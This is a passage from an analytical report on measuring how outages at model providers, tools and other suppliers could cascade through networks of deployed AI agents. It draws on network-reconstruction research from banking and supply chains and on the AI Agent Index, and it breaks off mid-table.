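The same traces help to estimate the chance that a large share of agents fail together. Suppose 240 of the 400 traced agents would fail in an outage at P, and 60 would fail in an outage at its rival Q. An outage at P alone would then bring down about 60% of the population, and an outage at Q alone about 15%. If P has a serious outage on one day in 1,000, the daily chance that more than half of all agents fail is also roughly one in 1,000, leaving aside events that hit several providers at once. The estimator has to get the frequency of outages from the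 providers' records, because even a complete map of dependencies wouldn't contain it.

Computer scientists use upstream sampling to find the people who can spread a message furthest through a social network. Borgs, Brautbar, Chayes and Lucier pioneered the method, according to *The Solution Distribution of Influence Maximization* (2020). It works because, if each link passes the message on with some probability, the chance that a source's message reaches a given person equals the chance that the person's upstream set contains the source. *A Thorough Comparison Between Independent Cascade and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered Models* (2024) states this equivalence formally. The share of sampled upstream sets that contain a source is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share of people that the source reaches.

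A random sample of agents is therefore likely to reveal the suppliers that matter most. A supplier upstream of 10% of agents would appear in about 40 of 400 traces, and one upstream of 1% has a 98% chance of appearing at least once. In a system with thousands of banks, a bank like Bank 1 would appear repeatedly in the traces of banks that fail if its default brings down a large share of the system. A sample could easily miss a bank that endangers only a handful of others.

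The social network models assume that one link is enough to pass the message on. But an agent may fail only after losing several suppliers, so the estimator also has to record each upstream party's failure threshold and how heavily it relies on the others in the upstream set.

The sample has to be random, which may be the hardest condition to meet. Operators who know their suppliers well are probably more willing to answer, and they may also have better backups. Suppose 40 of the 400 operators refuse, and 180 of the other 360 agents would fail. The share of all 400 agents that would fail is then between 45%, if none of the 40 missing agents would fail, and 55%, if all of them would. Without further assumptions about the refusals, a larger sample narrows this range only if a larger share of operators agrees to answer.

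### When one upstream set is nearly the whole system

Tracing an agent's dependencies takes little work when they form layers. For an agent with eight tools, the search might end once each tool service's model provider and cloud host are known. The search is much longer when agents call one another in loops. If each of 10,000 agents calls two others chosen at random, following these calls upstream from almost any agent leads to about 8,000 of them, so tracing one agent is almost as much work as mapping the whole system.

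Tracing one agent requires a check for each supplier of each member of its upstream set. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) notes that the method may require many searches of this kind that take a lot of computation. Tracing also tends to take more work when the risk of contagion is high. If we count only the links that would pass on a failure, the average upstream set is as large as the average outbreak from one random failure, because both averages count the same pairs of agents, in which the failure of one would reach the other. With a branching ratio of 0.8, for instance, both average five agents, including the one at the start. Close to a ratio of 1, where small errors in the ratio matter most, the upstream sets become very large.

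Following single tasks takes less work than tracing whole agents, and it is enough to estimate the average loss. In an earlier example, every agent relied on a data center for 1% of its function, on each of 90 other agents for another 1%, and on its own code for the remaining 9%. A random task therefore has a 1% chance of going straight to the data center, a 9% chance of staying with the agent, and a 90% chance of going to another agent, where the same probabilities apply. Eventually, 10% of tasks reach the data center, which equals each agent's ultimate exposure to it.

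A task passes through 10 agents on average, so following one task from each of 400 random agents would take about 4,000 questions. This would estimate the average exposure with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A complete map of 10,000 such agents would contain 910,000 links. So if losses pass on in proportion, a small fraction of the map is enough to estimate the average loss, even when every direct exposure is tiny and loops run through the whole system.

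Estimating the number of failures this way takes many more questions. One task can't show how close an agent is to its threshold, so the estimator must follow many tasks from each agent. Following 400 tasks from each of 400 agents would take about 1.6 million questions, more than the complete map requires. The method also doesn't work if agents along the way can fail, because a task may then stop at an agent that has switched itself off, even if the task would never have reached the data center.

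### Stopping before the end of the chain

An estimator can often tell whether an agent fails without finishing the trace. Counting all untraced reliance as safe gives the smallest possible loss, and counting all of it as lost gives the largest. If both losses are on the same side of the failure threshold, the rest of the trace can't change the answer.

Take the agent from an earlier section that sends 5% of its work to P and 19% through each of five tools. It fails if it loses more than half its function. These are the limits if the first three tools the estimator asks about all run on P:

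| Tools traced | Smallest possible loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 100% |
| One | 24% | 100% |
| Two | 43% | 100% |
| Three | 62% | 100% |

After checking three tools that all use P, the estimator knows that the agent will fail in an outage at P and can skip the other two. If none of the three had used P, the largest possible loss would have been 43%, and the estimator could have stopped there too. The estimator needs to check more tools only when some of the first three use P and others don't.

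The same idea can shorten searches through loops. If no party sends more than a fraction *c* of its work through others, at most *c*ᵏ of an agent's work is still untraced after *k* links. With *c* = 50%, about 6% remains after four links and less than 1% after seven. With *c* = 90%, it takes 44 links to get below 1%. If an agent must lose another 10% before it fails, tracing can therefore stop after four links in the first case and 22 in the second. When direct exposures are small, each link adds more parties to trace, because the work is divided among more suppliers. With 90 suppliers per agent, there can be 8,100 parties two links away.

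For cascades, the estimator can run the wave-by-wave procedure of the cross-holding model twice, once with all unknown reliance counted as safe and once with all of it counted as lost. An additional loss can never prevent a failure in that model, so the true number of failures lies between the two results. If most agents are far from their failure thresholds, the two results may be close together even when much of the reliance is unknown. If many agents are near their thresholds, one run may end with a few failures and the other with a collapse, and the estimator will have to trace more of the unknown reliance.

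### How much one missing link can change

In the cross-holding model, we can also calculate the largest error that a missing link could cause. Suppose the estimator's map leaves out another firm's stake in some firm, equal to a fraction *m* of that firm. Let *c* be the largest fraction of any firm that other firms own in reality, and *c*′ the largest such fraction on the incomplete map. The errors in all the firms' book values then add up to at most:

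*m* / ((1 − *c*)(1 − *c*′)) × the total value of the assets

Because of double counting, a firm's book value on the incomplete map can be up to 1/(1 − *c*′) times the value of all the assets in the system. The owner of the missing stake therefore lacks at most *m* times that amount. Other owners would have counted this missing value again on their own books, which can multiply the error by up to 1/(1 − *c*). The product of the two factors is 4 if *c* and *c*′ are both 50%, and 100 if both are 90%. At 90%, a missing stake of 1% could distort book values by as much as the value of all the assets.

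Market values are less sensitive because they exclude the double counting. Hemenway and Khanna (2015), in *Sensitivity and Computational Complexity in Financial Networks*, prove a limit on the error that divides by the smallest outside share only once. If the estimator wrongly assumes that outside shareholders own the missing stake, the total error in market values is at most 2*m*/(1 − *c*) times the value of the assets. For a missing stake of 1%, this limit is 4% of the assets' value when *c* is 50% and 20% when *c* is 90%.

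These errors cancel out across firms because the total loss before any failures doesn't depend on the map, but individual firms may still appear much safer or riskier than they are.

Hemenway and Khanna also construct a network that comes close to the worst case. Two firms own nearly all of each other, outside investors own 5% of each, and one of the two has an asset. A third firm owns 1% of the firm with the asset. Because each of the first two firms' value counts toward the other's, the book value of the firm with the asset is about 9.3 times the asset's value. The third firm's 1% stake is therefore worth 9.3% of the asset. An estimator who attributed the stake to a fourth firm would get the third firm's value entirely wrong.

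From results like this, Hemenway and Khanna conclude that when outside shares are small, estimating a firm's market value requires "almost perfect information about every cross-holding in the system". This is true in the worst case, but most networks require less. Errors are magnified only when cross-holdings form loops. Hemenway and Khanna show that in a network without loops, a 1% change in one holding can't change any firm's market value by more than 1% of the total assets. The error from omitting a stake in a firm also depends on that firm's book value. When *c* is 90%, omitting a 1% stake in a firm whose book value is a thousandth of all assets distorts the total of book values by at most 0.01% of the assets. An estimator can therefore concentrate on the largest firms and on groups of firms that own most of one another.

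A similar limit holds for agents. If the estimator's table leaves out at most a fraction *m* of each agent's work, and no agent in the table sends more than *c*′ of its work through others, the error in any ultimate exposure is at most *m*/(1 − *c*′). Leaving out 1% of each agent's work causes an error of at most 2 percentage points if *c*′ is 50%, and 10 points if it is 90%. Before any cascade begins, the estimate can put an agent on the wrong side of the threshold only if the agent's calculated loss is within this error of the threshold.

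For debts, *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017) derives limits on how much errors in the data on individual loans can distort the calculation of what each bank can pay. It also calculates the probability of a distortion of a given size when those errors are random. That probability is often more useful than the worst case, which may require all the errors to distort the result in the same direction.

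Even a regulator who knows every cross-holding may be unable to calculate the largest number of failures that a given total fall in asset values could cause, if the regulator doesn't know which assets will fall. Hemenway and Khanna prove that this problem is computationally intractable in some networks, including networks without loops. The difficulty comes from the thresholds. The wave-by-wave procedure quickly finds the failures for any one combination of losses, but there are far too many combinations to try them all.

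The result concerns the worst case, so a regulator who knew how likely each combination was could still estimate the likely number of failures by simulation. It also matters less when only a few suppliers can cause a large failure. With ten model providers and cloud hosts in total, each either working or down, there are only 1,024 combinations to check.

### When many small exposures average out

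An opposing argument is that a map is less necessary when exposures are many and small, because they average out. Amelkin, Venkatesh and Vohra (2021), in *Contagion and Equilibria in Diversified Financial Networks*, study the cross-holding model with firms that all have the same assets. Other firms together own the same fraction *c* of each firm and divide it at random. One method of dividing it is to place random points on a line and give each owner one of the segments between them. With this method and 1,000 firms, the largest holding in a given firm is typically about seven times the average.

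Despite these differences, Amelkin and colleagues prove that as the number of firms grows, almost all such networks behave like one in which every firm owns the same share of every other. If the failure threshold and failure cost are known, an estimator needs only the value of a firm's assets and *c* to find how many firms can fail and what each is worth.

As a rough calculation, suppose 500 of 1,000 firms fail and each failure costs the same amount. Another firm's stake in any one of them may easily be twice the average or close to zero, but its total loss is the sum of 500 independent shares, so it typically differs from the average by only about 4.5%. If half of 100,000 firms failed, the difference would be about 0.4%. Knowing exactly who owns whom would therefore hardly improve the estimate.

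The theorem's most important condition is that no firm, or small group of firms, holds a dominant share of the others. Amelkin and colleagues rule out, for example, a network in which all the shares of a given company that are owned by other firms go to a single firm chosen at random. The average holding is unchanged, but the averaging no longer works. The theorem also requires many firms. In their simulations, random and even networks still differed visibly with 100 firms. The theorem does not cover networks where each firm has only a few links, and Amelkin and colleagues place the dangerous middle range that Elliott and colleagues found among those networks.

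Even where averaging works, an estimator still has to know the firms' slack. Similar firms tend to reach their thresholds together, so the estimator could do without the map of links but would have to measure assets and thresholds very precisely.

The agents in the 100-agent example use too few tools for their individual losses to all be close to the average. Suppose each tool independently has a 60% chance of running on P. With eight tools per agent, the average loss in an outage is still 58%, but individual agents typically differ from it by about 14 percentage points, and 32% of them lose more than 60%. If each agent instead used 800 tools, each for 0.1% of its work, the typical difference would be 1.4 points. Only about 7% of agents would lose more than 60%, and practically all would lose more than 45%. In that case, an estimator who knew only the totals could predict the number of failures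 quite well, unless the threshold happened to be close to 58%.

This calculation sets no limit on P's market share, so a dominant supplier doesn't prevent averaging the way a dominant owner does. However, all the agents then share the same outage, and averaging only makes their losses more alike. An outage at P will therefore tend to bring down either nearly all of them or almost none.

The tools' providers also have to be independent of one another, but real tools may come in suites from one vendor. If the 800 tools belonged to eight suites of 100, each running on a single provider, the typical difference between agents would again be 14 points, even though the direct exposures would look just as small as before. Tracing a few dozen random agents would be enough to tell the two cases apart, because their exposures to P would be widely scattered if the tools came in suites and close together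 if the providers were independent.

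## Estimating contagion from an incomplete map: results from banking and supply chains

Banks seldom publish whom they lend to, but some central banks keep detailed records of these loans. Researchers with access to the records can test network reconstruction, which means estimating an unseen network from totals or from some of its links. They rebuild the network using only what an outsider would know, then compare the result with the real one. Others do the same with invented networks. Nobody can yet test reconstruction against a real network of AI agents, because no complete map of one exists.

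### Filling in a table from its totals

A bank's balance sheet usually reveals how much it has lent to other banks in total and how much it has borrowed from them. Suppose three banks have each lent 10 and borrowed 10. The standard way to fill in the individual loans is the maximum-entropy method, which spreads them as evenly as the totals allow. Andrecut (2016), in *Systemic Risk, Maximum Entropy and Interbank Contagion*, sets out the steps:

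1. Multiply each lender's total by each borrower's total and divide by the sum of all lending. Here every entry is 10 × 10/30, or 3.3.
2. Set the entries on the diagonal to zero, because a bank doesn't lend to itself. Each row now adds up to only 6.7.
3. Scale each row to match the lender's total. Every remaining entry becomes 5.
4. Scale each column to match the borrower's total. In this example the columns already add up to 10. With banks of different sizes, this step would usually upset the rows again, so the method repeats steps 3 and 4 until both fit.

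Now suppose that the banks actually lend in a ring:

| Lender | Estimate: to A | to B | to C | Actual: to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Each bank has capital of 7 to absorb losses, and a failed bank repays nothing. If B fails, the estimate implies that A and C lose 5 each and survive. In reality, A loses 10 and fails. A's failure then costs C 10, so C fails too. The estimated number of failures is one, but the true number is three.

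Even spreading understates contagion here because it replaces a few loans that could each bring down a lender with many that couldn't. It can also overstate contagion by linking groups of banks that don't lend to each other. Suppose four banks each lend 10, have capital of 3, and form two pairs that lend only within the pair. If one bank fails, only its partner fails too. The even estimate has each bank lending 3.3 to each of the other three, so a single failure would bring down all of them.

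For agents, the corresponding totals would be the amount of work each agent sends out and the amount each provider receives. If provider P handles 30% of all work, even spreading assigns 30% of every agent's work to P. With a failure threshold of 50%, the estimate is that no agent fails in an outage at P. But if each agent uses a single provider and has no backup, 30% of them fail. If P handles 60% of the work, the estimate is instead too high, with all agents failing when only 60% do. The estimated number of failures would be right only if agents divided their work among providers in similar proportions.

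### What the number of links adds

Andrecut tested the method on invented networks of 200 banks, in which the average bank had lent 1 unit and held 0.01 in capital. If that bank lends to all 199 others, its average loan is about 0.005, so one default would typically cost it at most half its capital. If it lends to only 20, its average loan is 0.05, and a default that destroys a fifth of that loan is enough to wipe out its capital.

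In the simulations, the share of banks that failed rose abruptly once defaults destroyed more than a certain fraction of each loan. This threshold was lower in networks with fewer links. The maximum-entropy estimate, which assumes that nearly every bank lends to every other, severely understated the failures. An estimate with the right number of links came closer, even though Andrecut placed those links at random.

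Mastromatteo, Zarinelli and Marsili (2011), in *Reconstruction of financial networks for robust estimation of systemic risk*, had earlier separated the effect of missing links from the effect of wrong loan sizes. In one set of invented networks, 50 banks each had capital of 0.3. Any bank lent to any other with a probability of 70%, and the size of each loan was a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers let each bank fail in turn, followed the resulting failures, and compared the average with several reconstructions:

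- Even spreading over all possible links gave too few failures.
- Using the right number of links, in a pattern that fitted the totals, gave a better estimate that was still too low.
- Using exactly the right links also gave too few failures, because the method still made the loans on those links as equal as possible.

An estimator who knows who lends to whom, but not how much, can therefore still underestimate contagion.

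Mastromatteo and colleagues also looked for the network that matched the totals with the fewest links. This tended to overstate contagion, so they suggest it as a cautious estimate when the true number of links is unknown. But it isn't a guaranteed upper limit. In the four-bank example, the two pairs have as few links as possible, yet they produce fewer failures than even spreading. In a ring of four banks, which has equally few links, one failure brings down all four. To be cautious, an estimator would have to try many sparse networks.

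The sparsest network was also less informative when loan sizes were very unequal. Most loans in the second set of networks were tiny, and the reconstruction could combine many of them into a few large ones and still match the totals.

### How much regulators would have to ask for

A regulator can rule out many of the wrong networks by requiring banks to disclose every loan above a certain size. Any loan they don't disclose must be below that size, so a reconstruction can't combine the undisclosed loans into a few large ones.

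Mastromatteo and colleagues lowered the disclosure threshold from 1 to 0.01 in networks with unequal loans. As the threshold fell, fewer patterns of links remained possible, and the number of links in the sparsest pattern came closer to the true number. The researchers propose setting the threshold low enough that few patterns remain possible and the sparsest one resembles the real network.

That may require a lot of disclosure. Given the distribution of loan sizes in these networks, about a quarter of the loans are above 0.01, and they account for about three quarters of the money lent. The regulator would learn about most of the lending from a minority of the loans, but only because their sizes are so unequal. If all loans were about the same size, a threshold would reveal either nearly all of them or almost none.

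A similar rule for agents might require operators to report every supplier that handles more than 5% of an agent's work. If every direct exposure were 1%, operators would report nothing, but the regulator would still learn that no direct exposure is above 5%. If agents send at most half of their work through other agents and tools, the limit on hidden exposure described earlier implies that no ultimate exposure exceeds 10%.

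This conclusion holds only if the share of work is a fair measure of the damage, which it isn't for a rare but essential step such as an identity check. So the rule would have to cover any supplier that an agent can't work without, however rarely the agent calls it.

### Seven methods in twenty-five markets

Most evidence from real networks comes from *The missing links* (Anand, van Lelyveld and colleagues, 2017), which compared seven reconstruction methods in 25 financial markets across 13 jurisdictions. The markets included loans between banks, payments and derivatives. Because the data were confidential, researchers in each jurisdiction ran the same code on their own records and shared only summary results. All the methods started from each institution's totals.

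Large lending networks were very sparse. The German one had an average of 592 banks and about 11,600 links, or 3.3% of the roughly 350,000 possible. Spreading each bank's lending evenly across the others would fill in nearly all the possible links. In the Italian network, about 72% of the average bank's interbank lending went to a single borrower.

Such networks are also hard to imitate by placing links at random. In Andrecut's tests, a random pattern needed about seven links per bank to match the totals to within half a percent, but the average bank in the Dutch network had only 3.4.

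No method was best at everything. The method that used as few links as possible was usually best at identifying which links existed, mainly because it rarely added a false one. The method that spread exposures evenly estimated their sizes well, as did a related method that first fits a statistical distribution to the totals.

These two methods were also the best at ranking banks by DebtRank, a measure of how much of the system's value is at risk when a particular bank is in distress. Even spreading severely understates contagion, but an estimate can get the level wrong and still rank banks correctly. Halving the estimated danger from every bank, for example, would not change their order. Banks that owe more also tend to be more dangerous in any pattern of lending.

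DebtRank also passes distress from borrower to lender in proportion to the size of the loan, whether or not the lender fails, so it matters less if one loan is slightly larger or smaller than a bank's capital. Anand and colleagues likewise infer that DebtRank depends more on the sizes of exposures than on the pattern of links. Both Andrecut and Mastromatteo's group instead counted banks whose losses exceeded their capital, which is a much harder test for a reconstruction.

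Parisi, Squartini and Garlaschelli (2020), in *A faster horse on a safer trail*, criticize such comparisons for relying on arbitrary measures of similarity. They prefer to judge each method by the probability it gives the real network. For a method that produces only one network, that probability is zero unless the network is exactly right. They agree that spreading lending evenly often gives accurate sizes for the loans that exist, although it also predicts loans that don't. Their own method draws the size of each link from a probability distribution, which gives a range of possible values.

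A range of possible networks is especially useful for estimating cascades. If 200 of 1,000 generated networks that fit the data collapse after a particular failure, an analyst who tested only one typical network could easily miss that risk. The 20% figure is a reliable probability only if the method generates realistic networks in realistic proportions.

For agents, these results suggest that total traffic could be a reasonable first guide to which provider's outage would do the most damage. This would require that the totals include work that reaches a provider through tools, and that requests to different providers matter about equally. Even a correct ranking of providers would not show how many agents would fail in an outage.

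### Counting the links of a few banks

An estimator can improve on the totals by counting the links of a small sample. Cimini, Squartini and colleagues (2014), in *Systemic Risk Analysis on Reconstructed Economic and Financial Networks*, assume that large lenders and large borrowers are more likely to deal with each other. If bank *i* has lent *a*ᵢ in total and bank *j* has borrowed *l*ⱼ in total, the probability of a loan from *i* to *j* is:

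*p*ᵢⱼ = *z a*ᵢ*l*ⱼ / (1 + *z a*ᵢ*l*ⱼ)

The number *z* is the same for every pair of banks, and a higher *z* means more links. The estimator counts the links of a few banks and chooses the *z* for which the formula predicts the same total for those banks. The formula then gives the probability of a link between each pair of banks in the system, and the estimator can generate as many networks as needed from these probabilities.

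The size of a loan in a generated network is the amount that even spreading would give, divided by the probability that the loan exists. Suppose even spreading would put 4 million between two banks, and the formula gives a 50% chance that a loan exists. When the loan appears, its size is 8 million. The average across many networks is then 4 million, so each bank's totals are right on average.

Cimini and colleagues tested the method on trade between countries in 2000 and on loans between banks on the e-MID market in 1999. For each sample size, they drew 100 random samples of countries or banks to see how much the choice of sample mattered. Counting the links of 5% of the countries or banks, rather than just one, generally halved the error in measures of the network's structure, and counting those of 10% reduced it to a quarter of its original level. At that larger sample size, the error was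 below 10% for several measures, including the size of the network's most densely connected core and the typical number of steps between two members.

The error in DebtRank was only about 0.5%, and it hardly depended on the size of the sample. This accuracy probably came mostly from the totals, which the method had for every country and bank. If the link counts had supplied much of the information, more of them should have reduced the error. The test placed every member of the network in distress at once and measured the total further damage. It shows that totals can be enough to estimate the overall effect of a common shock when distress spreads in proportion, but not that they are enough to predict whether one failure starts a cascade.

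Cimini and colleagues warn that the method works well only if totals are available for everyone and the formula describes how links really form. In their review *Reconstruction methods for networks*, Squartini, Caldarelli and colleagues (2018) note more generally that reconstruction usually assumes the visible part of a network is representative of the rest, which limits its accuracy when the real network is very uneven.

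Counting the suppliers of 5% of agents would take fairly little work. However, the formula treats each link as an independent random event, whereas several tools from one vendor may all run on the same provider. Small agents may also be as likely as large ones to use the most popular model. A data center that supplies most of the tools won't appear in the reconstructed network if nobody has a total for it.

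### Inferring links from things that move together

Some researchers infer links between banks from market prices instead of balance sheets. If the share prices of two banks tend to fall together, for example, the banks may be connected. Craig, Karamysheva and Salakhova compared five such methods with confidential data on 62 large European banks from 2013 to 2019.

All five methods reflected the loans and bonds that banks held in common. Some also picked up banks' direct holdings of one another's shares or bonds, but none reliably identified direct loans between banks. Craig and colleagues suggest that investors know little about these loans and that the loans are a tiny part of most banks' portfolios.

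An outsider could try something similar with agents by recording which ones fail at the same time. The banking results suggest that these records would be better at revealing shared suppliers than which agent relies on which. They could help estimate common shocks if they cover enough outages and give accurate times, but they would be much less useful for estimating how a failure passes from agent to agent.

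### Small errors and large differences

Theoretical results support both the view that a detailed map is essential and the view that totals are enough. *The price of complexity in financial networks* (Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2016) shows that small errors in what is known about the contracts between banks can cause large errors in the estimated probability of systemic default. In the model, as described in Battiston's lecture slides (2020), each bank's outside investments have random returns, which may be correlated with those of other banks. A bank's debt keeps its full value if the bank survives and only a fraction if it defaults.

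The ring of three banks shows how such a sudden drop in value can magnify an error. Suppose each bank has a 1% chance per year of failing by itself, independently of the others, and a default costs the lender 60% of its loan. Each bank has capital of 6.05. If every loan is 10, a default costs the lender 6, which it can survive, so the probability that all three banks fail in the same year is one in a million. If every loan is really 10.2, a default costs 6.12, so any failure brings down the whole ring, and the probability is about 3% per year. A 2% error in loan size therefore makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about 30,000.

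Hemenway and Khanna proved that the worst case is hard to find in some cross-holding networks, and it is also hard to approximate. Under an assumption that many computer scientists consider plausible, no fast method can always come reasonably close to the largest number of failures that a small fall in asset values could cause. In the networks that Hemenway and Khanna construct, a first group of firms fail if their own assets lose a little value. Firms in a second group own shares in several firms of the first group, and fail only if enough of those fail. Each firm in the second group brings down a long chain of other firms when it fails. To find the worst case, a regulator has to find the combination of first failures that brings down the most firms in the second group. A method that misses this combination also misses the chains that would follow, so its estimate can be far too low.

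Hemenway and Khanna also point out a conflict between accuracy and privacy. If a firm's market value depends strongly on one small holding, publishing accurate market values may reveal that holding. Holdings are therefore hardest to keep secret in the networks that require the most detailed information. Requiring outside shareholders to own a minimum share of every firm would ease both problems.

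### What link counts can establish

Other results need far less information. Glasserman and Young's limit on expected losses, described earlier, uses only balance-sheet totals and each bank's chance of failing by itself. Hamed Amini, Rama Cont and Andreea Minca proved that in large random networks, the number of links and the share of them that are "contagious" determine whether a few failures can spread widely. A link is contagious if the loan is larger than the lender's capital, so that one default would make the lender fail.

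The branching ratio in such a network is:

*β* = average of (contagious loans made × number of lenders) / average number of loans made

A bank with many contagious loans is more likely to fail when others do, and a bank with many lenders passes its failure on to more of them. The formula multiplies the two for each bank before taking the average, so a bank that has many of both counts heavily. These two networks have the same average number of loans and the same share of contagious ones:

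| | Even network | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers and lenders per bank | 5 of each | 3 of each for 90% of banks, 23 of each for 10% |
| Average number of loans made | 5 | 5 |
| Contagious loans | 10% | 10% |
| Branching ratio | 0.5 | 1.22 |

In the even network, a first failure leads to an average of two failures, including the first. In the network with hubs, it can spread to a fixed share of all banks, however many there are. An estimator who knew only the averages would miss this difference, but one who also knew the counts for each bank would find it, even without knowing who lends to whom.

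*Mapping Systemic Risk* (Smerlak, Stoll and colleagues, 2015) derives a related formula for the number of creditors per bank below which a single shock can spread through the whole network. The formula depends on interest rates and on how much banks borrow relative to their capital. With more creditors, each loan is smaller, so fewer loans are contagious.

Stutzer (2018) gives a further argument for relying on totals. *The Role of Entropy in Estimating Financial Network Default Impact* argues that an entropy-based estimate of unknown debts does not systematically bias estimates of how default losses are distributed. This is compatible with the finding that even spreading gives too few failures, because the distribution of losses and the number of banks that fail are different quantities.

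### The assumption that divides the two sides

The disagreement comes mainly from whether a failure destroys value or only passes on an existing loss. In slides about his work with Battiston and colleagues, Stiglitz explains that when defaults are costly, their number and structure matter, and the structure of the network can affect both.

Suppose bank B in the earlier table loses 8 on its outside investments. Its capital absorbs 7, so it can't repay 1 of the 10 it has borrowed. If it pays its creditors everything it can, the total loss is 8 in both versions of the table. In the ring, A bears the missing 1, and with evenly spread loans, A and C share it. But if a failed bank's creditors get nothing, the ring has three failures and the evenly spread network has one. An error in the map changes who bears the loss in both cases, but it changes how much value the failures destroy only when creditors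 get nothing.

A complete map isn't always necessary, even when failures are costly. Glasserman and Young's limit still holds with moderate bankruptcy costs, because enough of each loss leaves the banking system before it can build up. The results based on link counts hold even when a default wipes out the whole loan. They need no map because they assume the links are otherwise random, which makes arrangements like those of Hemenway and Khanna extremely unlikely. A real network may contain such an arrangement if, for example, firms with the same few suppliers also rely heavily on one another.

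*Systemic Risk in a Multilayer Financial Network* (Xi, Dou and Dang, 2026) simulates banks and firms that lend to one another. Most runs ended either in limited contagion or in the collapse of the whole system. Sharp rises in the average share of bankruptcies came mainly from more frequent collapses. An estimate of 30% bankruptcies could therefore mean a 30% chance that nearly all the banks and firms fail. Near the point where cascades begin to spread, a small error in the map could greatly change that chance.

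For each agent, the formula for the branching ratio would require the number of suppliers whose failure alone would stop it and the number of agents that rely on it. A refund agent that no other agent relies on adds nothing to the branching ratio, however fragile it is. If every direct exposure is smaller than the exposed agent's slack, no link is contagious, and a few scattered failures can't start a large cascade in a random network of this kind.

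The formula would give poor estimates if it included the largest model providers, since one hub with thousands of customers would dominate the average. Someone estimating the risk could instead treat the failure of such a provider as a common shock and apply the formula to the remaining agents and tools. Even then, the formula would work only if agents don't choose their suppliers in clusters and few of them have already lost most of their slack in the common shock.

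### Replacing firms with industries

Economists often have to estimate how a disruption spreads through supply chains without knowing which firms supply which. They usually know only how much each industry buys from every other. *Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2023) measured what industry-level data leave out, using a nearly complete map of the Hungarian economy in 2019 with 243,399 firms and 1,104,141 links between suppliers and buyers.

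A small example in the paper shows how the error arises. Two firms each produce a quarter of their industry's output, but their products end up in different industries. If the first firm shuts down, one industry further along the chain loses 25% of its output and another loses nothing. If the second firm shuts down, the first of those industries loses nothing and the other loses 33%. An estimate based on industry totals averages the two outcomes, so it wrongly gives losses of 12.5% and 16.7% in both cases.

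For the full economy, Diem and colleagues started with the share of workers each firm lost between January and May 2020, at the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic. They simulated how the resulting cuts in production spread to customers and suppliers, once using the map of firms and once using a map of 86 industries. They then created 1,000 other shocks that matched the original's size in every industry but hit different firms.

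| Simulation | Loss of national output |
|---|---|
| Industries only | 9.6% |
| Map of firms, with the actual job losses | 11.5% |
| Map of firms, with 1,000 other shocks of the same size | 10.5% to 15.3% |
| The same 1,000 shocks, if output always falls in proportion to inputs | 9.5% to 10.8% |

The industry-level estimate was too low by an average of 18.7% across the 1,000 shocks, and by 37.1% in the worst case. The largest losses occurred when the shock hit firms that many others depended on. An estimator who knew only the industries would get an estimate of 9.6% every time and could not tell that some shocks of the same size were much worse than others.

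The range is much narrower in the last row of the table, at 1.3 percentage points instead of 4.8. When output falls in proportion to inputs, the national total depends much less on which firms the shock hits, though losses in individual industries still varied widely. Under the more realistic assumption that firms can't do without some of their inputs, estimates for single industries ranged from about 60% too low to 150% too high.

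Industries are a poor substitute for firms because firms in the same industry differ so much. On average, two such firms overlapped by only 23.5% in the industries they bought from, weighted by spending, and 19.3% in the industries they sold to.

All of these losses are simulated, so the gap between 9.6% and 11.5% shows how much grouping firms changes the estimate within one model, but not which figure is closer to what happened. Hungary's GDP fell by 14.2% in the second quarter of 2020, but GDP is not the same as the simulation's total output. The map also leaves out imports and exports and assigns each firm a single product, which may make firms look more different than they are.

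An estimator might similarly group AI agents by purpose and treat all customer-support agents as one. This could work well for estimating the average loss across the whole population if losses pass on in proportion. To estimate the number of failures, the estimator would also need the agents in each group to have similar suppliers, backups and slack. Tracing a random sample from each group would show whether they do. If two support agents have as little in common as two Hungarian firms in the same industry, the group's average will be little help in estimating how many of its agents fail in a particular outage.

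## What can be learned today about the dependencies of deployed agents

Tracing a random sample of agents requires a list to draw the sample from, and nobody has compiled one. The closest substitute is the AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 products as of December 31, 2025. They used only public information and corrections from the companies. They chose products for their prominence, so the 30 are not a random sample. Different businesses may also have built thousands of agents with a single product.

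### What a list of model families leaves out

Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This may slightly overstate the concentration, since they also found that Chinese developers run their own models, and five of the products come from companies incorporated in China.

The size of the loss would depend on how much work each family handles, which the Index does not cover. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among providers. Even if all 30 handled the same amount of work, customers' choices on those nine could change one provider's share of the total by up to 30 percentage points. Some products also handle far more work than others.

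The name of a model family doesn't show which company runs the model, either. Businesses can use OpenAI's models through OpenAI or through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. On September 29, 2026, requests to AI services in Azure's Sweden Central region failed intermittently for about six hours. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), an update erased temporary copies of account information at a busy time of day, and the service that supplies this information received about 20 times its normal number of requests. Overloaded servers then failed an automatic health check and restarted, leaving even fewer to handle the load. The fault was in Microsoft's own system, so an agent that called OpenAI directly would probably have kept working, although a list of model families would put it under "GPT" along with the agents that used Azure.

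Tools have suppliers of their own. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the products support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, but we can't tell from this which tools a customer's agent uses or what those tools rely on. On July 16, 2026, a web search tool that GitHub offers to agents failed on 42% of requests for an hour, and on 82% at the worst point. GitHub (2026) traced the failures to the company that supplies the tool's search results, but did not name it. The tool had no backup source, so it recovered only when that company did. Any agent that used the tool was exposed to the company's failure, whatever model the agent ran on.

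Six of the products, all for businesses, also support a protocol that lets agents work with other companies' agents. These products are a likely place to find the loops of mutual reliance that make tracing dependencies laborious. But supporting the protocol doesn't mean that customers use it to make their agents rely on one another.

Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries in the Index (17%). The gaps are most common in how agents interact with other systems and in safety, where 135 of 240 entries are empty. They found no clear statement of how 16 of the 30 products access the web. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% replied, and only four offered substantive comments.

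If a survey asking operators about their agents' suppliers had the same 23% response rate, the share of agents that would fail in a given outage could lie anywhere in a range 77 percentage points wide.

### Who can see which links

Each company in a chain can see only the links near it:

| Company | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
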